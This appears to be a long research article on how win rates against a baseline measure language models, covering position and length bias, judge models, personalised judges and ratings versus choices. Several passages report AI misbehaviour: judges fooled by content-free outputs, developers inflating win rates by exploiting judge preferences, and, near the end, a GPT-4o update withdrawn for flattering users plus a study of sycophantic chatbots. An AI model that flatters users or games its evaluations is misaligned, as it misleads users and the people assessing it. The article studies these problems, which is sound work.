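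The same experiment measured position bias. The judges preferred a system's response 8.6 points more often when it came first than when it came second, which is more than the median published gain. This advantage varied across systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so it can change their ranking. A uniform advantage would only shift all the win rates. Suppose two systems are as good as the baseline, but only one has the 25-point advantage. If their responses always come first, the system with the advantage wins 62.5% of comparisons and the other wins 50%. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes the problem but requires twice as many judgments. In Anand's audit of published work, only about 16% of papers controlled the order.

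### Changing the opponent

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a mid-ranked baseline for leaderboards. Developers can test a candidate with just ten prompts and a few models, which are enough to identify baselines with few informative prompts. But a model's rank depends on the other models, so a leaderboard has to replace its baseline as models improve, and the old scores are then no longer comparable with the new ones.

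A middling baseline can also favour one group. The chilli soup and a creamy pasta both have an average utility of 1.5, but the pasta is worth 0 to spice lovers and 3 to everyone else. The spicy curry's win rate is 11.6 points higher than the mild one's against the soup, but only 1.5 points higher against the pasta.

Using several baselines makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but the developer still has to choose the mixture. If half the comparisons are with toast and half with chilli soup, the spicy curry leads by 67.8% to 65.9%. If three quarters are with toast, the mild curry leads by 73.8% to 71.0%. In the experiment with 22 baselines, adding more baselines brought the ranking closer to the all-pairs ranking, but by less than replacing the strongest model with a randomly chosen baseline did.

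A tournament that compares every pair of models needs no baseline. Xu and colleagues found that it improved agreement with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. Of the 190 pairs in their set of 20 models, AlpacaEval's single baseline ordered 17 differently from Arena, and the tournament ordered 13 differently. Both figures include a correction for length, which reduced disagreement more than the tournament did. Without the correction, the single baseline ordered 35 pairs differently.

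The paper also proposes a shorter tournament that works like a binary search. A new model is first compared with one near the middle of the ranking, then with a stronger or weaker one depending on the result. On a leaderboard of 20 models this takes five pairings instead of 19, and the rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from the full tournament.

Tournament rankings still depend on which models take part, just as a Borda count depends on the pool of responses. The spicy curry beats the mild one in 55.3% of direct comparisons, so it wins a tournament between the two. If the developer adds two plain dishes, each worth 0 to everyone, the mild curry has the higher average win rate because it beats plain dishes more often than the spicy one does. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the complete results gives the same order, so it doesn't help.

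Nash learning avoids this problem by replacing the fixed opponent with a search for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy always suggests the spicy curry, which beats the mild curry, the toast and the chilli soup, and adding more plain dishes doesn't change the result. When preferences form a cycle, the policy mixes dishes. In the earlier cycle of soup, curry and roast, it suggests each dish a third of the time and wins half of its comparisons with any of them.

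Like win rates within a group of samples, though, Nash learning doesn't give developers a score they can track over time. A policy that no other policy beats wins at least 50% of comparisons against every opponent, whether the available responses are all good or all bad.

### Professionals' work as the baseline

Most baselines are models that were available when someone built the benchmark. OpenAI's GDPval uses a more meaningful baseline, the work that a professional produced for the same task. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. The professionals who wrote the tasks averaged 14 years of experience, and a task takes an expert about seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's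 without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour.

The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025. Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports that by April 2026 the figures were 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

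These scores count a tie as a full win, so 50% doesn't mean that a model is as good as a professional. A model that tied every time would score 100%. One that wins 40% of comparisons and ties 15% scores 55%, but it would score 47.5% under the usual convention of counting a tie as half a win.

The scores may also come from different kinds of judge. According to ECO's *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026), OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, said in June 2026 that the newest models matched or beat people in about 80% of cases, and that the evaluator could be a person or an automated system. OpenAI's original automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) keeps the professionals' work as the baseline but uses a model judge that is also given a scoring guide, so its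 win rates aren't directly comparable with those from experts.

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their measure has no upper limit, because they could replace the professionals' work with output from increasingly strong models. That would keep the test informative as scores approach 100%, but the scores would no longer show how a model compares with a professional. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal successor to the original test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This gain is hard to interpret without the scores themselves. If they are win rates and the Bradley-Terry model holds, an increase from 50% to 56.2% is a gain of about 0.25 units of utility, while an increase from 90% to 96.2% is a gain of about 1 unit.

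Tasks can be unrealistic even when the baseline is meaningful. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* objects that self-contained tasks leave out much of a job, such as meetings and building trust with clients. GDPval also puts all the context a model needs in the prompt, and performance fell when the researchers supplied less. In GDPx, a test the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, models have to find the relevant information themselves, in one case among about 2,000 files. The best model completed 12% of the work, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. GDPx tests whether a model completes a task, not whether its work is better than a professional's, so its result doesn't conflict with GDPval's. But a win rate of 85% on fully specified tasks doesn't mean that a model can do 85% of a professional's job.

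### When to use the greedy response

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise developers to use a natural baseline where one exists. For example, a developer testing a new training method should compare it with the existing method and draw no conclusions about other pairs of models. The greedy response is the right baseline when users would otherwise receive it. The baseline's overall quality doesn't matter in that case, because a response that most users like less than the current one is a poor replacement, even if it would beat one from a rival company's model.

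The greedy response is a weak baseline if a simple alternative could also beat it. In the UserAlign study, random responses won about 44% of comparisons with the greedy one. If the greedy response is better than 56% of the model's samples, and a reward model always ranks responses as the user would, then the best of three samples beats it 1 − 0.56³ = 82% of the time. Real reward models make mistakes, so the actual win rate would be lower, but a personalisation method that wins 75% of comparisons with the greedy response may still be no better than best-of-3 sampling. Developers can check by comparing the two directly.

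The greedy response is also a poor baseline for comparing methods tested on different models, because each model has its own greedy response. Suppose one method raises a weak model's utility from 0 to 1.4, and another raises a strong model's from 2 to 2.4. Their win rates against their own models' greedy responses are 80% and 60%, but users would prefer the strong model's new response to the weak model's 73% of the time.

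## What changes when a language model judges in the user's place

Language models, not users, made most of the comparisons behind published win rates. A developer who maximises a win rate from AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard is therefore maximising a judge model's preference. Doing so produces the user's favourite response only if the judge and the user agree on which response is best.

### The judge's utility and the user's

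Let V(y) be the judge's utility for response y, just as U(y) is the user's. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reported win rate is σ(V(y) − V(b)), which doesn't include U. The response with the highest reported win rate is therefore the one with the highest V.

Suppose a judge scores dinner suggestions exactly as the user would, except that it adds 0.5 units for every 100 words a suggestion runs beyond the baseline response. The user finds long recipes tiresome.

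| Response | User's utility | Judge's utility | User's win rate | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry, same length as the baseline | 1.1 | 1.1 | 75% | 75% |
| Curry, 300 words longer | 0.4 | 1.9 | 60% | 87% |
| Curry, 600 words longer | −0.5 | 2.5 | 38% | 92% |

Each extra 300 words raises the reported win rate and lowers the user's, until the user would rather have the baseline.

Optimization seeks out such responses. Let D(y) = V(y) − U(y) be the amount by which the judge overrates a response. With the log odds as the score and a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is proportional to

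π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β) · exp(D(y)/β),

so training rewards a unit of the judge's error as much as a unit of the user's utility. With β at 0.5, training on the judge's verdicts makes the curry with 300 extra words five times as likely, relative to the short one, as it was in the starting model. Training on the user's own utilities would make it a quarter as likely. High agreement on ordinary responses gives little protection. In the earlier best-of-n example, the reward model misordered only 2% of random pairs, yet choosing the best of 100 samples cut the true win rate to 37%.

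### Judges that stand for a typical user

A generic judge receives the prompt and two responses but no information about the user, so its verdict stands in for that of an unspecified typical user. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared such judges with real people. The researchers had 32 models judge about 5,200 pairs of responses that visitors to Chatbot Arena had already voted on. GPT-4 Turbo rated each response on 29 properties, such as clarity, length and freedom from errors. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each judge's choices to estimate how often the judge prefers a response that is better on one property and equal on the rest.

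A response that avoided a severe error had a 76% chance of winning when GPT-4 Turbo judged, but only 63% when the visitors did. For moderate errors the figures were 58% and 52%, and minor errors made almost no difference to either. When a request contained a mistake or bias, GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured responses that corrected it, while the visitors gave this little weight.

The study probably exaggerates the gap. GPT-4 Turbo had also identified the errors, so its judgments partly reflected its own ratings. The visitors' votes came from many people, whose inconsistency pulls every estimate towards 50%. But inconsistency can't explain why the visitors and the model ranked the properties differently. A judge that detects errors the user overlooks may serve the user better, but the win rate it produces is then a poor measure of what the user prefers.

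Li and colleagues also showed that a developer can raise a model's win rate by exploiting the judge's preferences. They instructed GPT-4 Turbo to write responses with the three properties that GPT-3.5 Turbo most preferred for that kind of request. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 50% to 82%. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and the instructions followed its preferences, none of the four models tested gained more than 3 percentage points.

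These judges are now old, but current ones also differ from users. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 6,858 votes from people who had asked two anonymous models to build a website and then tried both results for at least a minute. Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of the votes from the code alone, and 69.1% when it was also given a recording of a software agent using each site. Gemini therefore disagreed with users partly because it lacked information, since they had seen the sites working and it had only read the code. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, did not improve significantly with the recordings.

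Votes are also noisy, so even a perfect judge wouldn't predict all of them. If people vote for the site they really prefer 80% of the time, a judge that identifies that site with probability a will match the vote with probability 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a). On this assumption, a judge that agrees with 65.6% of votes identifies the preferred site 76% of the time, and one that agrees with 69.1% identifies it 82% of the time.

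### Length bias and its correction

The best-known difference between judges and users is length bias, a judge's tendency to favour longer responses more than users do. Length-controlled AlpacaEval corrects for it by setting the length term of a fitted logistic regression to zero. For each model, the full regression is

log odds of a win = A + C · tanh(Δ/s) + G,

where A and G are the terms for the model and the instruction, Δ is the difference in length between the two responses, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so an enormously long response counts for little more than a very long one.

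Suppose that on a typical instruction A is 0.2, G is 0 and the length term is 0.6. The uncorrected log odds are 0.8, a win rate of 69%. Without the length term they are 0.2, a win rate of 55%.

Dubois and colleagues report that the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. It also made the benchmark harder to manipulate. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% without the correction, but only between 41.9% and 51.6% with it. In their study of 20 models, Xu and colleagues found that the correction halved the number of model pairs that AlpacaEval and Arena ordered differently.

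The correction removes the whole effect of length, including any preference for length that users share with the judge. In Li and colleagues' data, length was the property that visitors most preferred in responses to conversational requests. If length adds 0.2 to the log odds of a win for users and 0.6 for the judge, only the extra 0.4 is bias. Removing only that bias gives a win rate of 60%. The full correction gives 55%, which penalises the model for detail that its users wanted.

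Length bias also varies between judges. Puech and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-6 Luna, slightly preferred the shorter of two answers after controlling for who was asking and which teaching styles were being compared. But the bias remains a problem in training. Chi and colleagues trained two website-building models, one with a reward model given only code and the other with a reward model given only recordings of the sites in use. The second model's code was 36% shorter and its builds failed less often, at comparable quality.

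Correcting for length does not fix a judge's other weaknesses. Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) that even content-free outputs can get high win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

### Judges that stand for one described user

Researchers often evaluate personalised responses by giving the judge a description of the user. Puech and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna a written profile of a student's background and preferences and had it choose between two tutors' answers as that student would. For each pair of answers, they used both orders and both ways of assigning the labels A and B, sampled four choices for each combination, and averaged the log odds.

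To evaluate their method, EXACT, Yu and colleagues gave the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, a user's past choices instead of a profile. For each earlier prompt, the judge saw the response the user had preferred and the one the user had rejected. It then decided which of two new responses suited the user better. EXACT won between 72% and 78% of comparisons with the unmodified models. In the body of the paper, Yu and colleagues don't check the judge against the same ten users' own choices, although they had set some of those choices aside to test another part of the method. These users were also labellers whom OpenAI had trained to apply its researchers' standard for summaries, so even a judge that predicted their choices accurately might not reflect their personal taste.

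Puech and colleagues first tested their judge, GPT-6 Luna, against another model by giving the same 378,000 comparisons to Jev, from TypeSafe AI. When both judges had a preference, they favoured the same answer 80.7% of the time. They agreed 93.8% of the time in the 39% of comparisons where GPT-6 Luna gave its favourite the highest probability the method allowed, which implies only about 72% agreement in the rest. The researchers' personalisation method came first with both judges, so its success doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one model.

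However, agreement between two models is very weak evidence that either agrees with the user. With 80.7% agreement, the judges' average accuracy could be as high as 90.4% or as low as 9.7%, because exactly one judge matches the user's choice when they disagree about a pair, and either both or neither match it when they agree. If their errors were independent and equally common, each judge would be right 89% of the time, but the errors are unlikely to be independent because both judges read the same profile and miss whatever it leaves out. If the profile describes a nurse and both judges assume that she wants medical vocabulary, they will agree with each other even if she would prefer plain English.

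Language models also tend to have similar preferences. Li and colleagues correlated the weights different judges placed on the 29 properties. The average correlation was 0.83 among models with fewer than 14 billion parameters and 0.88 among those with more than 30 billion. Most models resembled one another more than they resembled the human voters.

The tutoring study shows the same pattern. Two of its authors judged 204 of the comparisons on behalf of the described students. The two models agreed with each other on 81.4% of these, but each agreed with the authors on an average of only 73.5%. The authors agreed with each other on 69.6%, so the models were about as good as a second person at guessing what a described student would like. Neither author was such a student, and one of them had written the profiles.

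### Checking judges against the people described

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) objects that personalisation researchers usually replace users with invented personas, simulated users or model judges, without knowing how faithfully these represent real users. Even when people check a model judge, they are often not the users it is meant to stand in for. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), for example, six graduate students checked a judge on 32 comparisons by choosing on behalf of a beginner or an advanced programmer.

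In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) found low and inconsistent agreement between people described in profiles and the models judging on their behalf. The models did better when they could state how certain they were. They then did about as well as human third parties, and better on the cases where the models were most certain. Matching third parties is a low standard, since they also have to guess what someone would prefer from a profile.

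Past choices may be more informative than a profile. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators. They gave a model up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgments and tested whether it could predict that annotator's verdicts on other pairs of responses. The model first predicted whether the annotator would prefer either response and, if so, which one. Accuracy was up to 9.9 points higher than for a judge with no information about the annotator. The largest gains came from adding the annotators' spoken explanations of their choices, which most developers don't have. Adding recordings of how annotators moved through the interface often made predictions worse.

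The 9.9-point gain is the best result from many combinations of models and examples, so a typical gain would be smaller. The annotators who most often disagreed with the majority were also among the hardest to predict. A personalised judge would be most useful to these people, because a generic judge already does reasonably well for someone with ordinary tastes.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with real people. It brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had given their preferences two years earlier, and had each of them compare four models without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then took each participant's place in the same experiment, guided by that person's profile. The simulated users ranked the four models much as the real ones had. But the simulated users predicted individual judgments far less well than people's own earlier choices would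 have, and were more sensitive than real users to the order of the responses.

Both results can easily occur together. Suppose 65% of users prefer model A to model B, and the simulator ignores the profiles and picks A at random 65% of the time. It reproduces A's win rate but matches the individual user in only 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of cases, hardly better than a coin toss. Such a judge could help choose one model for everyone, but not a response for a particular person. Models newer than GPT-4o may be better simulators, but a correct overall ranking wouldn't show that they predict individual users' preferences any better.

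Other recent tests are also discouraging. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) used real users' reactions to personalised research reports. Four judges received information about the user and six examples, then predicted whether the user had liked a particular output. They did no better than always guessing the more common answer. The test was deliberately hard, pairing each disliked output with a liked one in a similar style. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026), models judged whether search results were relevant. Giving them a persona changed most models' judgments only slightly, and didn't consistently bring those judgments closer to human ones. A win rate from a judge with a persona may therefore differ little from the same judge's win rate without one.

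Simulated users can also make personalisation look easier than it is. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that estimates a user's tastes from a few choices. The model predicted 95.3% of the choices of simulated users with very diverse preferences, compared with 90.4% for a model that treated all users alike. For the real people in the PRISM dataset, the figures were 61.8% and 60.1%. People's inconsistency accounts for some of the difference in accuracy, but a developer who looked only at the simulated results would expect the method to help real users much more than it did.

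Against this background, the strength of the UserAlign study is that half of its 960 participants chose for themselves.

### When a model judge is good enough

Developers still have good reasons to use model judges. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) describes them as scalable, internally consistent and inexpensive, whereas each comparison in GDPval took a human expert over an hour. Model judges can also be very accurate when the question has a checkable answer. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone for a user, the judges agreed with people on 95.7% of the scoring criteria in a check of 100 recorded runs. Deciding whether an agent met a stated requirement is much easier than deciding which of two good answers someone would prefer.

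Model judges are often adequate for preferences too, if the difference is large. Suppose a judge overrates or underrates one model relative to another by up to 0.3 units of utility. An error of that size can't reverse the 1.4-unit lead that corresponds to an 80% win rate, but it can reverse the 0.2-unit lead that corresponds to a 55% win rate. This argument fails if the developer trained the model on the same judge's verdicts, because training may have produced the large lead by increasing the judge's error. Evaluating with a different judge helps only if that judge doesn't share the error.

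A developer who wants a model to judge in users' place should therefore test it against those users' own choices, on the kinds of prompts and responses that the evaluation will contain. The model should match those choices almost as often as the users repeat them, and clearly more often than it does without the user's profile. As a control, the developer can give the model another user's profile. If accuracy doesn't fall, the user's own profile isn't helping. For a judge that represents a whole group, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) recommends comparing its predictions with the full distribution of the group's answers, since a judge could match the majority's answer and still miss how much the group disagrees.

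The kind of errors a judge makes matters as much as how many it makes. If a judge reverses the user's choice at random in 20% of comparisons, a true win rate of 70% becomes 62%, but the order of the responses stays the same. If the errors favour long or confident responses, the order can change. Developers can look for this bias by checking whether the judge's disagreements with users depend on such features. They should repeat the check with people after training, because training may produce kinds of response that the first check didn't include.

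A small sample of human judgments can also correct a judge's win rate. Suppose the judge gives a new model a win rate of 70% over thousands of prompts, and users judge a random 300 of the same pairs. If users prefer the new model 6 percentage points less often than the judge does on those 300, the corrected win rate is 64%. When the judge and users agree on 90% of pairs, this estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the 300 human judgments alone. When they agree on only 75%, about the rate in the tutoring study, the standard error is 2.9 points, so the developer would do just as well using the human judgments alone.

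## Why winning a comparison is not the same as satisfying the user

Even when the judge is the user and the user's preferences never change, a win rate measures preference, not satisfaction. Satisfaction here means how well the user thinks a response, seen on its own, serves their purpose. Someone who asks what to cook tonight gets one recipe and wants to know whether it will do. In a comparison, the same person sees two recipes and says which is better, usually before cooking either.

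### Whether the better response is good enough

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% win rate means that the response's utility to the user is 2.2 units higher than the baseline's. Whether the response satisfies the user also depends on the baseline's own utility. Suppose the user finds a response of utility U good enough with probability σ(U), so that a response of utility 0 is good enough half the time.

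| Utility of the baseline response | Baseline good enough | Utility of the new response | New response good enough | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6.0 | under 1% | −3.8 | 2% | 90% |
| −1.1 | 25% | 1.1 | 75% | 90% |
| 2.0 | 88% | 4.2 | 99% | 90% |

In the first row the user nearly always gets something useless, and in the last row the user was already well served.

A developer who knows how often users find the baseline acceptable can work out a minimum for how often they find the new response acceptable, without using the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose users find the baseline acceptable on 80% of prompts and prefer the new response on 90%. Both must be true on at least 70% of prompts, and on those the new response is acceptable because it is better than an acceptable baseline. If the baseline is acceptable on only 20% of prompts, the same reasoning guarantees just 10%. This assumes that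 users apply the same standards whether they see one response or two, which they may not.

Chatbot Arena collects some information about absolute quality, because visitors can vote "both are bad" as well as choose a winner or declare a tie. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Visitors voted "both are bad" in 17.0% of comparisons and declared a tie in 18.7%. Even strong models often received "both are bad" votes. Among pairs of models whose versions never changed, the share was 14.5% for the strongest third of pairs and 20.4% for the weakest third.

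These figures don't show how often a single answer fails. A "both are bad" share of 17% means that each model fails 17% of the time if the two always fail on the same prompts, but about 41% of the time if they fail independently (0.41² ≈ 0.17). Some voters probably also pick the less bad of two bad answers, which would make the true failure rate higher.

*RSI Arena* (2026) describes a smaller arena, with four days of voting at a conference in San Francisco and online. Of the 1,291 votes that passed the organisers' checks, 129 (10%) were "both are bad". The models, visitors and questions were all different from those in the larger arena, so the drop from 17% doesn't show that people have become more satisfied.

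Rankings usually discard this information. When Chen and colleagues estimated each model's strength, they counted a "both are bad" vote as an ordinary tie, with half a win for each side, so two models that never gave an acceptable answer would each score 50% against the other.

In HUMAINE, Prolific's study of 28 models, participants could choose only one of the two models or a tie, both for an overall winner and for four separate qualities. Petrova and colleagues report that 10% of the verdicts on the overall winner were ties, compared with 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. A tie on safety could mean that both models were trustworthy or that neither was. Prolific suggests that the leading models may have reached a similar standard, or that safety didn't come up in many of the conversations.

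The tie rates also suggest that people often choose a winner for reasons other than how well it did the task. For task performance and reasoning, the tie rate was 32% among the youngest participants and 39% among the oldest. Since only about 10% of overall verdicts were ties, people must have named an overall winner in at least a fifth of comparisons even though they judged the two models equal on the task. Tone or presentation may have decided these cases. Both can matter to satisfaction, but the losing model may have been just as useful to someone who needed a correct answer.

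In HUMAINE, GPT-4.1 read the transcripts and scored them on a five-point scale. Its average score for whether the user had achieved their goal was 4.32, and 92.6% of conversations scored 4 or 5. Each comparison involved two conversations and 90% of comparisons had a winner, so about 45% of all conversations lost. Even if every conversation that scored below 4 was among the losers, about 84% of the losing conversations still scored 4 or 5. If GPT-4.1 was roughly right, users usually achieved their goal even in the conversations that lost. However, a transcript can't show whether the advice worked, and a participant can seem satisfied with a wrong answer.

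People gave their own ratings only in a pilot study, in which 514 participants completed six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals, using a different model for each. They rated each model on 30 aspects of the experience. Petrova and colleagues found that participants didn't distinguish between many of these aspects, so they reduced them to the four qualities that the main study measured with comparisons.

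### Seeing one response or two

A second response also changes what the user notices about the first. The standard demonstration comes from Hsee (1996), who asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. One group saw both dictionaries, another saw only A, and a third saw only B. Read the Sequences, a collection of essays on reasoning, gives the average prices:

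| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |

Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so 20,000 means little to them by itself, while anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. When the two dictionaries are side by side, people can easily see that B has twice as many entries.

Hsee calls this explanation the evaluability hypothesis: when people judge something alone, they rely on the features that are easy to evaluate, which aren't always the important ones. In later experiments, Hsee (1998) found that people valued a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more highly than a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones, but only when they saw one set at a time. A review by Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein documents such reversals in many studies. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring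 A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) retells several that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein collected. In one, a congressional candidate who would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction does better in a direct comparison with a candidate who would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions, but the second candidate does better when each is judged alone.

Suppose a user wants to eat less salt. One recipe contains 900 mg of sodium and has a cramped layout, and the other contains 1,800 mg and is pleasant to read. A user who doesn't know how much sodium is normal might value them at 0.5 and 1.0 when shown only one. A user who sees both can compare the sodium, and might value them at 2.0 and 0.5 instead. With the readable recipe as the baseline, the low-salt one would win 82% of comparisons, although users who received it alone would be less satisfied than users who received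 only the baseline.

In this example the comparison is the better guide to what the user wants, since it reveals a difference that the user cares about and would otherwise miss. But a comparison can also make people care about differences that will never affect them. *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) points out that people often choose between options side by side and then experience only the one they chose, so they can mispredict how happy an option will make them. A user who compares two illustrations for a slide might choose the slightly sharper one every time, giving it a 100% win rate, yet be equally happy with either one alone.

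Whether side-by-side evaluation helps therefore depends on why the user overlooks a feature when seeing one response. It is useful for a feature like salt, which affects the user's health even if unnoticed, but less so for sharpness, which matters only if somebody sees it.

Researchers could test for such reversals in chatbot responses by randomly assigning people either to rate one response or to compare two, using the same prompts and responses for both groups. No well-known experiment seems to have done this. Existing work compares ratings with choices, which is a related but slightly different question.

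### When ratings and choices disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), annotators rated individual Alpaca responses from 1 to 7 and separately chose between pairs, with the option of calling them equal. The researchers then checked whether annotators chose the response with the higher rating. In 500 comparisons, the two formats disagreed about 59% of the time.

That figure is less dramatic than it looks, because most of the disagreements involved a tie in one format:

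| Result | Share of the 500 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same response | 27.3% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| Equal ratings, but a preference in the direct choice | 27.5% |
| Different ratings, but a tie in the direct choice | 17.5% |
| The two formats favoured opposite responses | 14.2% |

Only the last row contains reversals. When ratings and choices both produced a preference, they agreed 66% of the time. That is close to the 68% of the time that people repeated their own choices in the three-day study. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore explain the reversals, without any systematic difference between ratings and choices.

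Bansal and colleagues describe cases in which annotators seem to have applied different standards, but the evidence for a general pattern is weak. According to the abstract, annotators rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy when choosing between responses. Yet in the main text's example, annotators chose the denser response, which had received a low rating.

The format also affected which training method looked better. The researchers built two systems that chose the best of 64 responses from Alpaca, one using a reward model trained on ratings and the other using a reward model trained on choices. Human annotators then compared both with text-davinci-003, AlpacaEval's original baseline, on 553 new instructions. The system trained on choices won 45.1% of the direct comparisons, and the one trained on ratings won 39.2%. When annotators rated the responses individually, the two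 systems performed about the same, improving on plain Alpaca by 4.3 and 5 percentage points. With 553 instructions, the first gap is only about two standard errors and the second is well within chance. Still, a developer who reported only the direct comparisons would have claimed an advantage that didn't appear in the ratings.

More recently, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested model judges on three altered versions of a response, one more assertive, one wordier and one more flattering, all following the instructions equally well. The judges changed their verdicts in favour of the altered versions more often when they compared two responses than when they scored each one separately. This may be because a judge that has to choose between two equally good responses can only use superficial differences to decide, while a judge that scores them can give both the same score.

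Comparison gives a superficial feature more weight here, but gave such a feature less weight in the dictionary experiment. The dictionaries differed greatly in something important, while the altered responses were equally good at the task. Side-by-side judgments may therefore be most useful when responses differ in substance, which leading models' answers to everyday questions often don't. However, the 2025 results concern models, and people may react differently to assertiveness or flattery.

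### Immediate preference and later benefit

Users normally judge a response as soon as they have read it, before they can know how well it will serve them. Suppose someone asks whether a business plan is sound. Right after reading, the user values a flattering answer 1.5 units more than a critical one, so the flattering answer wins 82% of comparisons. A year later, having lost money, the user would value the critical answer 3 units more, and the flattering answer would win 5% of comparisons.

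The best-known case of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In an account published that May, OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, A/B tests had suggested that the small number of users who tried the new version liked it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

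A small additional reward can change what training favours. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, but users give the flattering answer a thumbs-up 80% of the time and the honest one 60%. If the thumbs-up rate is added to the main reward with a weight above 1.5, the flattering answer has the higher total.

Neither kind of data that OpenAI described in the GPT-4o case was a win rate against a fixed baseline, though the case is sometimes taken as a warning against training on preferences. A thumbs-up is a rating of one response by the person who asked for it, which is close to satisfaction as defined here. In an A/B test, nobody compares two responses side by side. A developer who replaced win rates with thumbs-up data to get closer to satisfaction would therefore have had the same problem as OpenAI. Thumbs-up clicks, like most win rates, record judgments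 made soon after the response is read.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues report two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

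This is good evidence that ratings and willingness to return can increase while the advice gets worse. It is not conclusive evidence of harm, because the researchers measured what people intended to do rather than what happened to their relationships, and some participants may have been in the right. It also doesn't show how flattery affects win rates. A flattering answer might look even more appealing next to an honest one, or it might look insincere.

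Asking users to compare the answers later wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a user who has acted on one answer knows how it turned out but can only guess about the other. To measure later benefit, a developer would have to randomly assign users to receive different answers and ask each group afterwards how things went. This would lose the greater sensitivity that is the main attraction of paired comparisons.

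### Ratings and rising standards

Ratings are an alternative to comparisons, because a user can rate a response without seeing another one. They have three main weaknesses: people who have given one response the top score can't score a better one higher, different people use the scale differently, and people's standards change over time.

In the study by Bansal and colleagues, about 80% of responses from a model that is now very weak scored above 4 out of 7. Many scored a 7, so a better response couldn't have scored higher. Annotators gave both responses the same rating in about 41% of pairs, but called only 31% of pairs equal when they chose between the responses directly.

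*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) notes that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people. Suppose Ann gives one to any recipe she could cook, which is 90% of them, and Ben gives one only to recipes he would make again, which is 40%. If 80% of a system's users are like Ann and the rest are like Ben, its approval rate is 80%. If only half are like Ann, the approval rate falls to 65%, even though the recipes and everyone's opinions of them are the same. Comparisons avoid this problem because each person applies the same standard to both responses.

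Users' standards also change over time. Chen and colleagues tested this with the 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. They assume that a voter rejects both answers when even the better one seems to fall below the voter's standard. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair.

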